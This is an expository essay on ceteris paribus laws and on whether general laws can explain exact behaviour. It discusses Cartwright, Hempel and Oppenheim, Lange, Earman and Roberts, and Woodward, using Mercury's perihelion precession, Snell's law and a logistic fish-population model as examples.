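# Ceteris paribus laws and the truth of general explanations of exact behaviour

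## The problem: general explanations and exact outcomes

A law of nature is a general statement about how things of some kind behave. For instance, planets move on ellipses, light bends by a fixed rule when it passes from air into glass, and the price of a good rises when demand for it rises. Scientists explain particular events by citing such laws. They also cite mechanisms, which are parts whose organized activities produce a phenomenon. A biologist, for example, explains why a child receives only one of a parent's two copies of a gene by describing how the copies separate when egg and sperm cells form. But the exact behaviour of a particular planet or cell, meaning what it does on a particular occasion in full quantitative detail, usually departs from the general account. Other causes may be acting, several causes may combine, or the account may be only approximate.

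In her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, which includes the essay *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argued that laws used in these ways are not true, however well they explain. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether a general explanation can be true of a case whose details it gets wrong and, if it cannot, whether something false can explain the case. The question now arises in an unusual form for people who study neural networks. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, specify its behaviour completely, while researchers' explanations of that behaviour are partial and approximate.

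### The orbit of Mercury

According to Kepler's first law, each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If that were exactly right, Mercury would keep retracing the same ellipse, and its perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun, would stay fixed relative to the stars. But the ellipse slowly rotates. In *Advance of Mercury's Perihelion*, Bertschinger, Taylor and Wheeler (2014) draw the ellipses for 1900 and 2000, with the later one slightly rotated from the earlier.

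The rotation is tiny, and astronomers know it very precisely. *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2017) reports a value of 575.3100 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty of 0.0015, based on radio measurements of the distance to a probe orbiting Mercury. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the rotation is roughly one millionth of the angle the planet travels.

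Park and colleagues also divided the total among its causes. To find each planet's share, they computed the motions of the solar system numerically, repeated the computation with that planet's mass set to zero, and took the difference in Mercury's rate.

| Source of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
| --- | --- |
| Venus | 277.42 |
| Jupiter | 153.99 |
| Earth and Moon | 90.89 |
| Saturn | 7.32 |
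| Mars | 2.48 |
| Uranus, Neptune, asteroids, Mercury's own mass, interactions | 0.20 |
| *All of the above* | *532.30* |
| General relativity (the Sun's mass) | 42.98 |
| Flattening of the Sun | 0.03 |
| General relativity (the Sun's rotation) | −0.002 |
| **Total** | **575.31** |

Other sources put the planets' part slightly lower, at 531 or 531.5, perhaps because different ways of extracting a rate from a computed orbit give slightly different results. Some give a total nearly ten times as large. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, start from about 5,550 arcseconds per century as observed from Earth (the components they list add up to nearer 5,600). About 5,025 of these come from the precession of the equinoxes, a slow swing of the Earth's axis that shifts the direction from which astronomers measure and does not involve Mercury.

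The ellipse law goes wrong here because an orbit in Newton's theory is an exact ellipse when two bodies attract each other and nothing else acts on them, whereas seven other planets also pull on Mercury. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where the m's are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. None of these forces alone gives Mercury's path, so an astronomer adds them up, with their directions, and works out the motion from the sum. The total effect on Mercury's orbit cannot be divided exactly into one share per planet, because Venus alters the Earth's orbit and so changes the Earth's pull on Mercury. This interaction, an effect of one cause that depends on the state of another, changes the total by −0.02 arcseconds.

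Newton's theory, with every planet included, still falls short. Will (2018), in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance*, recounts the history. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the planets' pulls left about 43 arcseconds per century (in modern figures) unaccounted for. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, or small changes to the inverse-square law. Neither worked, and in November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity gave the missing amount. To a first approximation, the Sun alone turns the ellipse in each orbit by an angle of

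6πGM / c²a(1 − e²),

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the ellipse and e its eccentricity, a measure of how far it is from a circle. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. If light travelled infinitely fast the term would vanish and Newton's answer would be left, so Newton's theory is an approximation whose error, in this case, anyone can calculate.

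An explanation can give the right total and still be wrong. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke and his collaborators claimed that the Sun was flattened enough to contribute 4 of the 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's anomalous precession. That would have left about 39 for the theory of gravity to supply, as a rival to general relativity by Carl Brans and Dicke predicted. General relativity with a nearly round Sun gives the same total. Later measurements reduced the estimated contribution of the Sun's flattening to the 0.03 arcseconds in the table.

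A rate per century describes only part of Mercury's exact behaviour, because the perihelion also wobbles as it advances. Jupiter causes the largest single wobble that Park and colleagues fitted, which has an amplitude of about 7 arcseconds.

### The covering-law model

Most people would say that Newton's theory explains the part of the advance that the planets cause, but the most influential philosophical theory of explanation makes this claim hard to defend.

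According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion of the subject begins with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). The classic statement of the model is Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass tube first and widens it, so the mercury sinks. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The explanation combines particular conditions (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot) with general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the column first falls and then rises.

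Hempel and Oppenheim call the sentence that describes the event the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. They set four conditions on a sound explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that are necessary for the deduction, it must be testable by experiment or observation, and its sentences must be true. Philosophers came to call this the "covering-law model" because the explanation brings the event under a law. Hempel notes in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that the name is commonly used for the deductive type.

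Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans of a correct explanation to be true. They considered requiring only that it be well confirmed by the available evidence, but rejected this because an explanation could then be correct in one century and incorrect in the next, when better evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an account was never a correct explanation. Read strictly, the truth requirement disqualifies the Newtonian account of Mercury's orbit, including the 532 arcseconds per century of perihelion precession that it gets nearly right, because Newton's laws are not exactly true.

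Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. An explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had the explanans beforehand could have predicted the event. Many everyday explanations fail this test. We might say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have deduced the accident from the blowout alone. They considered such explanations incomplete, at best pointing to where the missing laws and conditions might lie.

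The model requires laws of a demanding kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), until the later twentieth century philosophers took laws to be true universal statements that also hold in cases that might have happened but did not. A strict law holds without exception whenever its stated conditions are met. Much of science works without strict laws. For example, lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but not in everyone, and rising demand raises prices unless something else pushes them down. Such generalizations hold "other things being equal", in Latin *ceteris paribus*, and have exceptions when read as universal.

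### Three ways of getting the facts wrong

Critics of the covering-law model had mostly complained that it counts too many things as explanations. For example, a law linking falling barometer readings to storms lets us deduce a storm from a falling reading, so the model counts the reading as part of an explanation of the storm, even though it did not cause the storm. Cartwright argued instead that the model counts almost nothing as an explanation, because true covering laws are scarce.

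She claims that we explain by ceteris paribus laws, by the composition of causes and by approximations, and that the fundamental laws get the facts wrong in all three. Mercury's orbit illustrates each of these. It would be an ellipse if the other planets were absent, the pairwise forces on the planet have to be added up, and Newtonian theory underpredicts the advance of its perihelion by 43 arcseconds per century.

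Her main example of a ceteris paribus law is Snell's law, which relates the angle θ at which light strikes a boundary to the angle θₜ at which it continues on the other side: sin θ / sin θₜ = n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ are constants of the two materials. The optics textbook she used gives the law without qualification on page 21. Some 500 pages later, it states that the law is true only of isotropic materials, which have the same optical properties in every direction. In other materials, the light generally splits into two rays. She adds that the unqualified law cannot be a rough statistical truth either, because most materials are not isotropic.

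This puts the covering-law theorist in a dilemma. Without the qualification, the law covers most cases but is false, and according to the theory, false laws can't explain anything. Adding the qualification may make the law true, but then it covers only the few cases where conditions are ideal. Some critics even argue that a law with an open-ended "other things being equal" has no definite content. Yet physicists use Snell's law to understand light in materials that are only nearly isotropic.

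A defender can answer that each of these explanations abbreviates a true law that nobody has yet written down. Cartwright objected first that there may be no such law, since laws may govern only some parts of nature, and second that even if there is one, an abbreviation of an unknown law is only an assurance that an explanation exists. The second objection seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how orderly nature is. But it shows only that the unknown law cannot be anyone's present reason for accepting the explanation, and the law might still be what makes the explanation correct.

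The composition of causes raises a different difficulty. In Cartwright's example, salting the water shortens the cooking time of potatoes, and altitude lengthens it. Each generalization holds while the other factor stays fixed, but neither gives the cooking time in salted water at high altitude. There is probably a precise answer that ordinary cooks don't know. But Cartwright argued that when causes covered by different theories act together, there is often no law for the combined case.

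### Fundamental and phenomenological laws

Cartwright's claim was narrower than the title of her book suggests. Physicists distinguish phenomenological laws, which describe what happens in a certain kind of situation, from fundamental laws, the basic equations with which they explain such descriptions. Cartwright held that phenomenological laws are true of real things, or might be, but she denied this of fundamental laws. The claim that Mercury's perihelion advances by 575 arcseconds a century is phenomenological, while the law of gravitation and Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism are fundamental. Phenomenological laws can also describe things people cannot see, such as the current of electrons that leaves one kind of heated wire.

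She held fundamental laws to the standard of facticity, a name she credits to the philosopher John Perry. Facticity requires a law to describe truly what the objects it covers do. Fundamental laws fail this standard, and if they are "amended to be true, they lose their fundamental, explanatory force".

She nevertheless accepted causal claims. She once planted camellias in composted manure. Camellias grow well in rich soil, but the manure was still warm, and their roots cannot tolerate heat. Many died because the soil was hot. She knew of no law that camellias in hot, rich soil die, and some thrive in it. She then supposed that the facts about camellias are irreducibly statistical, and that 62 per cent of plants in exactly these circumstances die. Someone could know that law and every other law about camellias without knowing that the heat explains the deaths and the richness explains the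 survivals.

The burst tyre and the camellias are the same kind of case, but Hempel and Oppenheim consider the explanation of the first incomplete, while Cartwright considers the explanation of the second perfectly good. They disagree about whether someone who has correctly identified the cause of an event must also supply a law. Cartwright thinks not, so she can say that Venus helps to turn Mercury's orbit while denying that the law of gravitation truly describes how Mercury moves.

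### The argument and the replies to it

The problem can be put as a short argument.

1. A law explains an event only if the law is true.
2. The law cited in a general explanation is a statement of what happens in the case at hand.
3. What happens in that case differs from what the law states.

It follows that the law does not explain the event. Statements 2 and 3 imply that the law is false of the case, and statement 1 implies that false laws cannot explain. The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion would rule out most of what passes for explanation in science. Some philosophers accept part of this conclusion and say that fields without universal laws offer no genuine explanations. That position is hard to maintain if physics is one of those fields. Others, including many who have worked on causal explanation since about 1990, cite causes or mechanisms instead of universal laws. This changes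 the form of the problem but does not remove it, because a description of how a mechanism works can also fail to match what the mechanism does in a particular case.

Everyone else has to deny one of the premises, and Cartwright denied the first. She thought it obvious that fundamental laws explain what happens and also that they misdescribe it, so she concluded that a law's power to explain does not depend on its truth. Later writers on idealization, the deliberate use of fictions such as frictionless planes, have also argued that falsehoods can explain. They need to say why some falsehoods explain and others, such as the claim that the planet Vulcan exists, do not.

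A larger group denies the second premise because they hold that the law does not state what actually happens. Kepler's ellipse might describe what a planet would do if nothing interfered, or what planets normally do. The law of gravitation might describe a capacity, a lasting power to attract one another that massive bodies have whether or not anything moves accordingly. The law can then be true even if the planet's actual orbit departs from it. But it is difficult to connect a law of this kind with the actual orbit, which is what needed explaining.

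The third premise also has opponents. Some say that the effect stated in the law does occur, as one part of a larger effect. On this view, the Sun and Venus each pull on Mercury with the force Newton calculated. Whether such component forces exist, or only their sum, is itself disputed. Others say the difference is too small to matter. An error of one part in a million is a good reason to call the ellipse law approximately true, at least when explaining why Mercury keeps circling the Sun, but it doesn't help explain why the perihelion moves, because the error is then what needs explaining.

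A reply that works for one of the three uses may fail for another. Adding the condition "if no other planets are present" makes the ellipse law much more accurate, because Mercury's path would then be much closer to a fixed ellipse. But no such condition makes Newton's theory exactly right. Even with every other planet gone, the Sun alone would still turn Mercury's orbit by 43 arcseconds a century, whereas the theory predicts no turning.

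## What "other things being equal" adds to a law

An astronomer can say exactly what the condition "if no other planets are present" rules out. Most "other things being equal" clauses are less precise, and they serve different purposes.

### Kinds of clause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the philosopher Gerhard Schurz in separating comparative clauses from exclusive ones. A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same. For example, other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to have an accident. The two situations being compared differ only in the driver's blood alcohol and whatever the alcohol itself changes. The road may be icy, as long as it is equally icy in both.

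An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. Kepler's ellipse law needs one, since keeping Venus's pull constant would not make Mercury's orbit an ellipse. The law that rising demand raises prices needs both kinds of clause, because it assumes that supply stays the same and that there are no price controls.

Researchers can test a comparative law without knowing what the other factors are. They split a sample at random, change one factor in one half only, and compare the results. The two halves will be alike in everything else, apart from random error. But comparative laws seldom hold in all circumstances. Schurz proved that they do so only when the causes do not interact, in a technical sense he defines. Forces in Newton's mechanics meet this condition, because a stronger pull in one direction adds to a body's acceleration in that direction whatever other forces are acting.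 In most systems causes do interact, so even a comparative law usually needs an exclusive clause to specify where it holds.

Exclusive clauses can be definite or indefinite. A definite clause names what it excludes, as "when both materials are isotropic" does for Snell's law of refraction. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) attribute the use of "other things being equal" in such cases to laziness, because the speaker could state the condition instead. An indefinite clause excludes every disturbance without naming each one. For example, "other things being equal, birds can fly" has to allow for penguins, clipped wings, oil spills and so many other exceptions that nobody could list them all. Most of the philosophical dispute is about indefinite clauses.

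### False or empty

Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, drew a dilemma about such clauses from Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988). His example is the law of thermal expansion, according to which a heated metal bar lengthens by

ΔL = k · L₀ · ΔT,

where L₀ is its original length, ΔT the change in temperature and k a constant of the metal. If someone is hammering the bar inward at one end, it may not lengthen by that amount, so the law as it stands is false. We could add "unless someone is hammering on the bar". But a rigid casing around four of its six sides would also spoil the result, and some hammering does no harm, since light taps on a slippery surface just push the bar along. We could end the list by adding "in the absence of other relevant factors". Then the law seems to amount to the claim that the relation holds when it holds, which is true but tells nobody anything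 about metal bars.

One response is that claims with open-ended clauses are not laws. Lange rejects this because scientists treat such claims as laws, using them to explain events and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. He thinks scientific practice is the only standard for judging a philosophical account of laws, so philosophers can't dismiss the parts of that practice that don't fit their account.

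Lange's own answer is that scientists already agree, well enough, on what counts as a disturbance. Borrowing a point from Wittgenstein, he argues that no rule contains complete instructions for its own use, so it is unreasonable to demand them of a law. Lange (2002) gives an everyday example. In the eighteenth-century British navy, a man could be a commissioned officer only if he was an aristocrat, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown exceptional gallantry as a sailor, or something like that. The list is open, but we can tell roughly what else belongs on it. By contrast, someone who claims she can run a four-minute mile but adds a new exception after each failure (not on this track, not on sunny Tuesdays in March) has not committed herself to anything.

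On this answer, whether a hammer blow counts as a disturbance depends on how accurate a prediction the investigators need. If they can tolerate a small error, they may properly use the formula to predict the bar's length, even though the actual length will differ slightly. Lange concludes that the law prescribes which claims people ought to use to justify a prediction about a bar, rather than describing how bars behave. A prescription isn't false of the hammered bar, so the dilemma goes away. But it is hard to see how a rule for predicting a bar's length explains why the bar grew, and Lange acknowledges that his account still has to show how laws, so understood, explain their instances.

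Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, also doubt the comparison with rules. The claim that an apple is red is complete without an escape clause, even if we can't state all the rules for using the word "red". They worry too that a scientific community that relied on unspoken agreement could change its mind about what counts as interference whenever the data came out wrong. Astrologers similarly explain away failures by saying that only trained practitioners know when birth times and personalities go together. In their 2002 paper with Smith, Earman and Roberts softened their position, allowing that Lange's account might be exactly right for hedged laws, though not for fundamental physics.

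### Explaining cases the law does not cover

Snell's law seems to escape the dilemma, since physicists can say what its clause excludes. Besides the condition that both materials are isotropic, Lange adds, among other things, that the light must be of a single wavelength and that there must be no electrical potential difference across the boundary. But Cartwright's difficulty arises after the conditions are stated, because physicists who have the refined law still keep the unrefined one for materials that the refined law does not cover.

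She thinks they do this because the unrefined law records what kind of explanation they are prepared to give. In a nearly isotropic material, the two rays lie close together and close to the angle that Snell's law predicts. Physicists explain the direction of both rays by the angle at which the light came in, just as they would for a single ray in glass. The refined law does not justify this. If they also had a law that the angles in every anisotropic material are quite different from those Snell's law predicts, they would have to stop. Before the full electromagnetic theory of light, they had no law either way, so extending the explanation was a decision. They may have had good reasons for it, such as a belief that physical processes are continuous, but they did not deduce it from known laws.

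This example is most convincing for the period before electromagnetic theory. With that theory, a physicist can calculate both rays and see how far the simple law is off, so the explanation then rests on a law. Cartwright claims that in most cases no wider theory is available.

Cartwright's camellias are such a case. She had one hedged generalization about rich soil and another about heat, but no law for soil that was both rich and hot. In her statistical version of the example, 62 per cent of the plants die, 38 per cent survive, and the same law applies equally to every plant in the bed. This rules out the hidden difference that a defender of covering laws will suppose separates the dead plants from the survivors. To learn which factor explains which outcome, she says, one still has to look in the gardening book.

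The example shows that people can give an explanation without a covering law for the case. Her further claim, that all the laws together would leave the matter open, is less clearly right. Those laws would presumably include the death rates in hot, poor soil and in cool, rich soil. Someone who knew these rates would have strong evidence that heat kills camellias and richness helps them. She could reply that no law justifies the further step from such rates to a claim about what explains this plant's death.

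### Completing the law

Other philosophers have tried to give the indefinite clause content by treating it as a stand-in for a missing condition, a "completer", that would make the law strict. Jerry Fodor proposed this for psychology. Keil, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, gives a typical generalization from that debate: if Tom wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, he will go there to get it. Tom might fail to go because he has a stroke, and psychology has no vocabulary for strokes. Fodor thought that scientists could state such exceptions in the vocabulary of a lower-level science such as neurology or biochemistry, or at worst physics.

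The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting a beer, which may be one physical state in Tom and another in someone else. Each of these states is a realizer of the desire. A completer is a further factor that, together with a given realizer, is strictly sufficient for the behaviour, although neither is sufficient alone. The simplest proposal is that "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if every realizer of A has a completer. Stephen Schiffer objected that a mental state can be realized in so many ways that its realizers are very unlikely to all have completers. Fodor accepted this and relaxed the condition, so that a realizer may lack a completer for one law as long as it has completers for many other laws about the same mental state.

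The relaxed condition counts some false laws as true. Peter Mott's counterexample is the supposed law that, other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt. Perhaps no realizer of thirst has a completer that leads to eating salt. But the realizers of thirst do have completers for many other laws, such as those about drinking, so the condition counts the salt law as true. We can prevent this by requiring enough realizers of thirst to have completers for eating salt in particular.

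Schiffer concluded that psychology and the other special sciences (roughly, the sciences from biology upwards) have no laws of their own. Earman and Roberts discuss his example, "If a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it". She may not do so if she wants something else more, and psychology can allow for that. But there are probably many physical conditions that would also stop her and that don't correspond to any state of mind a psychologist would recognize.

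Keil points out that even if completers exist, saying so makes no real progress until someone can specify them. Cartwright had made much the same complaint about the claim that hedged laws abbreviate unknown strict ones. Her camellia example raises a further problem for Fodor's account. If the deaths are irreducibly a matter of chance, it is doubtful that any added factor would make hot soil strictly sufficient for death. Without such a factor, the generalization that hot soil kills camellias would be false on Fodor's account, even though it explains the deaths.

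Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey asked for less. They compared the clause to a cheque. Whoever asserts a hedged law promises to explain each exception when it turns up, and the law is no good if the promise can't be kept. As Earman and Roberts restate the proposal, "other things being equal, whatever is F is G" is true, and not trivially so, if it meets three conditions:

1. F and G are properties of a kind that can appear in laws.
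2. Whenever something is F but not G, an independent fact explains why. To count as independent, the fact must also explain something else, which neither follows logically from the failure nor results from it.
3. There is at least one actual case in which something is F and the law helps to explain why it is G, or an independent fact explains why it is not.

Mercury's orbit illustrates the purpose of the second condition. The orbit departs from an ellipse partly because of Venus, which also explains changes in the Earth's orbit, so an astronomer who cites Venus meets the condition. Astronomers who cited Vulcan did not meet it, because there was no such planet.

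The conditions also admit laws that nobody would accept. Earman and Roberts tested them on the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Both properties are respectable. A glass marble is spherical and does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. Presumably a similar explanation exists for every other sphere that fails to conduct. The marble also satisfies the third condition. The claim therefore counts as a true law, although a body's shape has nothing to do with whether its material conducts. We could establish in the same way that spherical bodies do not conduct electricity, with copper balls as the exceptions.

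The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects similar cases from other critics. James Woodward showed that, on such accounts, all charged particles accelerate at any rate you choose, other things being equal. In Schurz's example, a person who looks to the right will, other things being equal, see a kangaroo. Schurz also proved that the proposal amounts to the claim that whenever something is F, some independently identifiable cause determines whether it is G. This is too weak, because the cause need not have anything to do with F, and also too strong, because some outcomes happen by chance and have no such cause.

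The proposal lacks a requirement that F be relevant to G. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can add one without circularity, because they think we understand this sort of relevance through the idea of a law. That may be too pessimistic, since we don't need a theory of laws to recast a copper ball as a cube and check whether it still conducts. Invariance accounts start from experiments of this kind.

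### Provisos in applying a theory

Lange credited his dilemma to Hempel, but Hempel was mainly concerned with how scientists get from a theory to a prediction. Suppose we break a bar magnet in two and hang the pieces close together, at the same height, on long thin threads. We expect them to swing into a straight line. The theory of magnetism does not guarantee this, because a strong magnetic field from elsewhere could turn the pieces parallel to each other, and a draught could disturb them. We also have to assume that nothing else affects how they turn. Hempel calls this assumption a proviso.

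A proviso is an assumption, made when applying a theory to a particular case, that our description of the case leaves out nothing that affects the outcome. Hempel considered replacing provisos with probabilities, but the theory of magnetism would then have to include figures for how often draughts interfere with magnets, which is outside its scope. He found the phrase "ceteris paribus" unhelpful because it doesn't specify which other things must be equal, or what they must be equal to.

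Scientists can sometimes state the proviso exactly. To predict the motion of a double star from Newton's theory, we must assume that only gravity affects the two stars. This excludes friction, radiation pressure and, in Hempel's example, the influence of angels. It seems impossible to list all such influences in the language of mechanics, but we don't need to, because the f in Newton's second law, f = ma, stands for the total force on a body. The proviso need only be that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other.

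Earman and Roberts argue that Lange and many others have confused a condition on predictions made from a law with a clause inside the law. The law of thermal expansion is false unless we qualify it. A draught or a third star doesn't make Newton's second law false, only a prediction that ignored it. Earman and colleagues add that astronomers use Newton's laws to calculate how small other forces must be to be neglected. They could not do that if the laws held only when those forces were absent.

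Adding "other things being equal" to a law partly answers the argument that general laws are false of particular cases. An astronomer who predicts a fixed ellipse for Mercury has assumed that only the Sun pulls on it. The law of gravitation can still be true even though that assumption is false. The qualification does not help with the missing 43 arcseconds, because there the theory itself is inexact.

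Lange's reading has some basis in Hempel's text. After explaining how to state the proviso for the double star, Hempel adds that anyone who applies the theory must still assume that they have counted every relevant influence in the total force. He ends by saying that the idea of a proviso has no precise explication. Keil uses a different argument to reach a conclusion close to that of Earman and Roberts. He argues that "other things being equal" refers implicitly to the circumstances of a particular occasion, so it can qualify a statement about a single case but not a general law.

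If the clause belongs to a law's application rather than to the law itself, scientists still have to tell a violated proviso from a false theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. They supposed the same about Mercury and were wrong. Hempel's longest example concerns the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured the charges on tiny oil drops and found that they were all multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found charges well below it. Millikan blamed Ehrenhaft's results on dust on the drops, evaporation or a failing battery. Ehrenhaft tried hard to rule these out but still got the same results, which nobody has fully explained. Physicists gradually came to ignore them because others could not generally reproduce them, while Millikan's ideas held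 up in quite different applications.

If scientists always blamed failed predictions on some unspecified disturbance, their theories would lose all power to predict or explain. Hempel thinks that in ordinary periods of research they avoid this by considering only the kinds of disturbance that accepted theories recognize. They look for a stray electric field but not for telekinesis, because no accepted theory gives them a way to check for it.

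### Are there any such laws?

Earman and colleagues deny that any science has ceteris paribus laws. They say the standard examples from physics have definite conditions. The law of thermal expansion is exactly true if no external stresses act on the boundary of the bar, a condition that covers interference from hammers, casings and the like. The condition for Kepler's ellipse is just as definite. They also deny that these examples are laws. Each follows from laws together with an assumption about the situation, such as the absence of stresses or of other bodies, and no law of nature makes that assumption true.

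The equations of fundamental physics contain no "other things being equal" clause. Earman and Roberts give the example of Einstein's field equation, which relates the curvature of spacetime to matter and energy without qualification. They claim only that the laws of present theories would be strict if those theories were true. On this view, the law of gravitation needs no such clause either. It contains no reference to time, so by itself it cannot describe a planet's path, correctly or incorrectly.

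Lange had anticipated part of this. If the law of gravitation gives the total force between two bodies, it is false whenever they also carry electric charges. If it gives only the gravitational part of the force, it is true only if that part exists separately, which Cartwright denies. Earman and colleagues see no good reason to deny it. So their case for strict laws in physics depends partly on whether component forces are real.

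They have a separate argument, which they consider decisive, against all hedged laws. Suppose someone claims that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs. We can't infer that a particular F is a G, because other things may not be equal. We can't even infer that it is probably a G, because we can't estimate how often other things are equal. We might add the assumption that nothing is interfering in this case. If we can state that assumption in a checkable form, we can write it into the law, which then becomes strict. Otherwise, our prediction rests on an untestable assumption, and testing the prediction proves nothing about the law.

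The step from a checkable assumption to a strict law seems too quick. A vet can examine a bird and find nothing to stop it flying without being able to list everything that could ground a bird. She has checked only for the problems she could think of. But on Hempel's account, astronomers are in a similar position when they assume they have counted all the forces on a star, and Earman and colleagues don't think this makes Newton's laws untestable. They would probably answer that an astronomer can at least state the assumption exactly. The argument is also weaker against comparative laws, since a randomized experiment makes other things roughly equal whether or not anyone can list them.

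Earman and colleagues consider other ways of confirming a hedged law. Finding that Fs are usually Gs in some large population confirms only a statistical claim about that population. Explaining away all the exceptions is not enough either, because we could do the same for the claim that white substances are safe to eat. Many of them are safe, and there is presumably a good chemical explanation for each one that is not. Doing both would give us a statistical fact and a set of explanations, and Earman and colleagues see nothing that the hedged law would add. Harold Kincaid suggested that evidence for a law could also come from its becoming more accurate as conditions get closer to those its clause requires. Earman and Roberts reply that we can recognize this only if we know what the conditions are, and in that case we can put them in the law.

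Pietroski and Rey argue that anyone who denies that the special sciences have laws must either accept that these sciences explain nothing, which is hard to believe, or show how they explain without laws. Earman and colleagues begin with what scientists do when they assert a hedged law. If an oncologist says that, other things being equal, smoking causes cancer, she could spell out what she means by saying that lung cancer is more common among smokers, and that compounds from tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. Each of these statements is definite and testable. On one version of their proposal, the hedged sentence is just a loose abbreviation of all this information. They also suspect that it is a mistake to assume that explanation has to rest on laws. In this they are close to Cartwright on the camellias, though they disagree with her about physics.

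Earman and colleagues' own discussion reveals a weakness in the abbreviation view. If the oncologist came to believe that some common cause leads people both to smoke and to develop cancer, she would withdraw her hedged sentence while still accepting all the evidence she had cited for it. Earman and colleagues therefore sketch a second version, in which asserting the sentence also expresses a commitment to a research programme aimed at explaining cancer by smoking. A simpler explanation for her withdrawal is that she had been making a causal claim all along and now thinks it is false.

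## Hedged laws as claims about stability, normality or mechanism

Some philosophers base their accounts of hedged laws on experiments such as recasting the copper ball as a cube. Others take hedged laws to describe what normally happens, or what a mechanism does when it works properly. Observations can count against a hedged law on any of these readings, so the law need not be false or trivial.

But a law can be true on such a reading and still do little to explain a case that doesn't fit it. If rich soil helps camellias, that may explain why one plant thrived, but it is less clear how it helps explain why another plant in the same soil died.

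### Invariance under interventions

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward argues that a generalization can explain if it is invariant, whether or not it counts as a law. It is invariant if it would still hold under a relevant range of changes. The most important changes are interventions, which set one variable to a chosen value without disturbing variables that are not its effects. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) developed the idea against the view that every successful explanation must appeal to laws.

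According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Y = f(X) meets their minimum requirement for invariance if Y takes the value that f gives for at least two values of X, one of which results from an intervention. The claim that bodies conduct electricity because they are spherical fails this test, since the copper cube conducts as well as the ball did.

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, applies the requirement to the logistic equation, which ecologists use to predict how populations grow:

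dn/dt = r · n · (1 − n/K).

Here n is the size of the population, r is the growth rate per head without competition for resources, and K is the largest population the habitat can sustain. Suppose a lake can sustain 1,000 fish and r is 0.5 per year. With 800 fish in the lake, the population grows at a rate of 0.5 × 800 × 0.2 = 80 fish a year. If we remove 400 of them, the equation gives 0.5 × 400 × 0.6 = 120 a year, because the remaining fish compete less. If the population then grows at about that rate, the equation is invariant under our intervention.

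While we are removing the fish, the equation is false of the lake, because it has no variable for removals. Suppose that people go on catching 120 fish a year. The population stays at 400, although it should be growing according to the equation. In *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, Woodward and Hitchcock allow a generalization to explain an event only if it is true of the actual values of its variables, so the logistic equation does not explain why the population stays constant. A longer equation that subtracts the catch does explain it, and the logistic equation is one part of that longer equation. Saying that the fish are still multiplying at 120 a year and that the catch cancels this out treats the logistic part as describing something real, and Cartwright denies that component forces are real.

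Lange objects that the requirement is too weak to separate laws from accidents, and so cannot account for the special power of laws to explain. Woodward and Hitchcock think that accidents do fail it. All golden spheres are less than a mile across, but that generalization would not hold in the required way under any intervention on its variables. The generalizations that pass differ, in their view, only in degree. An equation may hold for a wide or narrow range of values, and be more or less sensitive to background conditions. The range that matters depends on the subject. Certain drugs and brain operations would make selfish people generous, but economists don't mind that their assumptions about self-interest would then fail, as long as such cases are rare. They care much more about whether those assumptions still hold after a change in prices or in what people know.

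This reply seems adequate if the aim is to say what makes a generalization useful in explanations, but it gives up the sharp boundary that Lange wants.

### Stability and the interests of a science

Lange draws the boundary by considering whole sets of statements. A set of truths is stable if its members would all still have been true under every supposition consistent with all of them. Lange argues that the laws of nature form a stable set, and that no set containing an accident does, apart from the set of all truths. Suppose, for example, that all the wires on a table happen to be copper, and all the pears on a tree happen to be ripe. Take a set of truths that includes the fact about the wires but not the one about the pears, along with everything that follows logically from its members. This set is consistent with the supposition that either some wire is not copper or some pear is not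 ripe. But under that supposition we have no general reason to give up the fact about the pears rather than the one about the wires, so the set is not stable.

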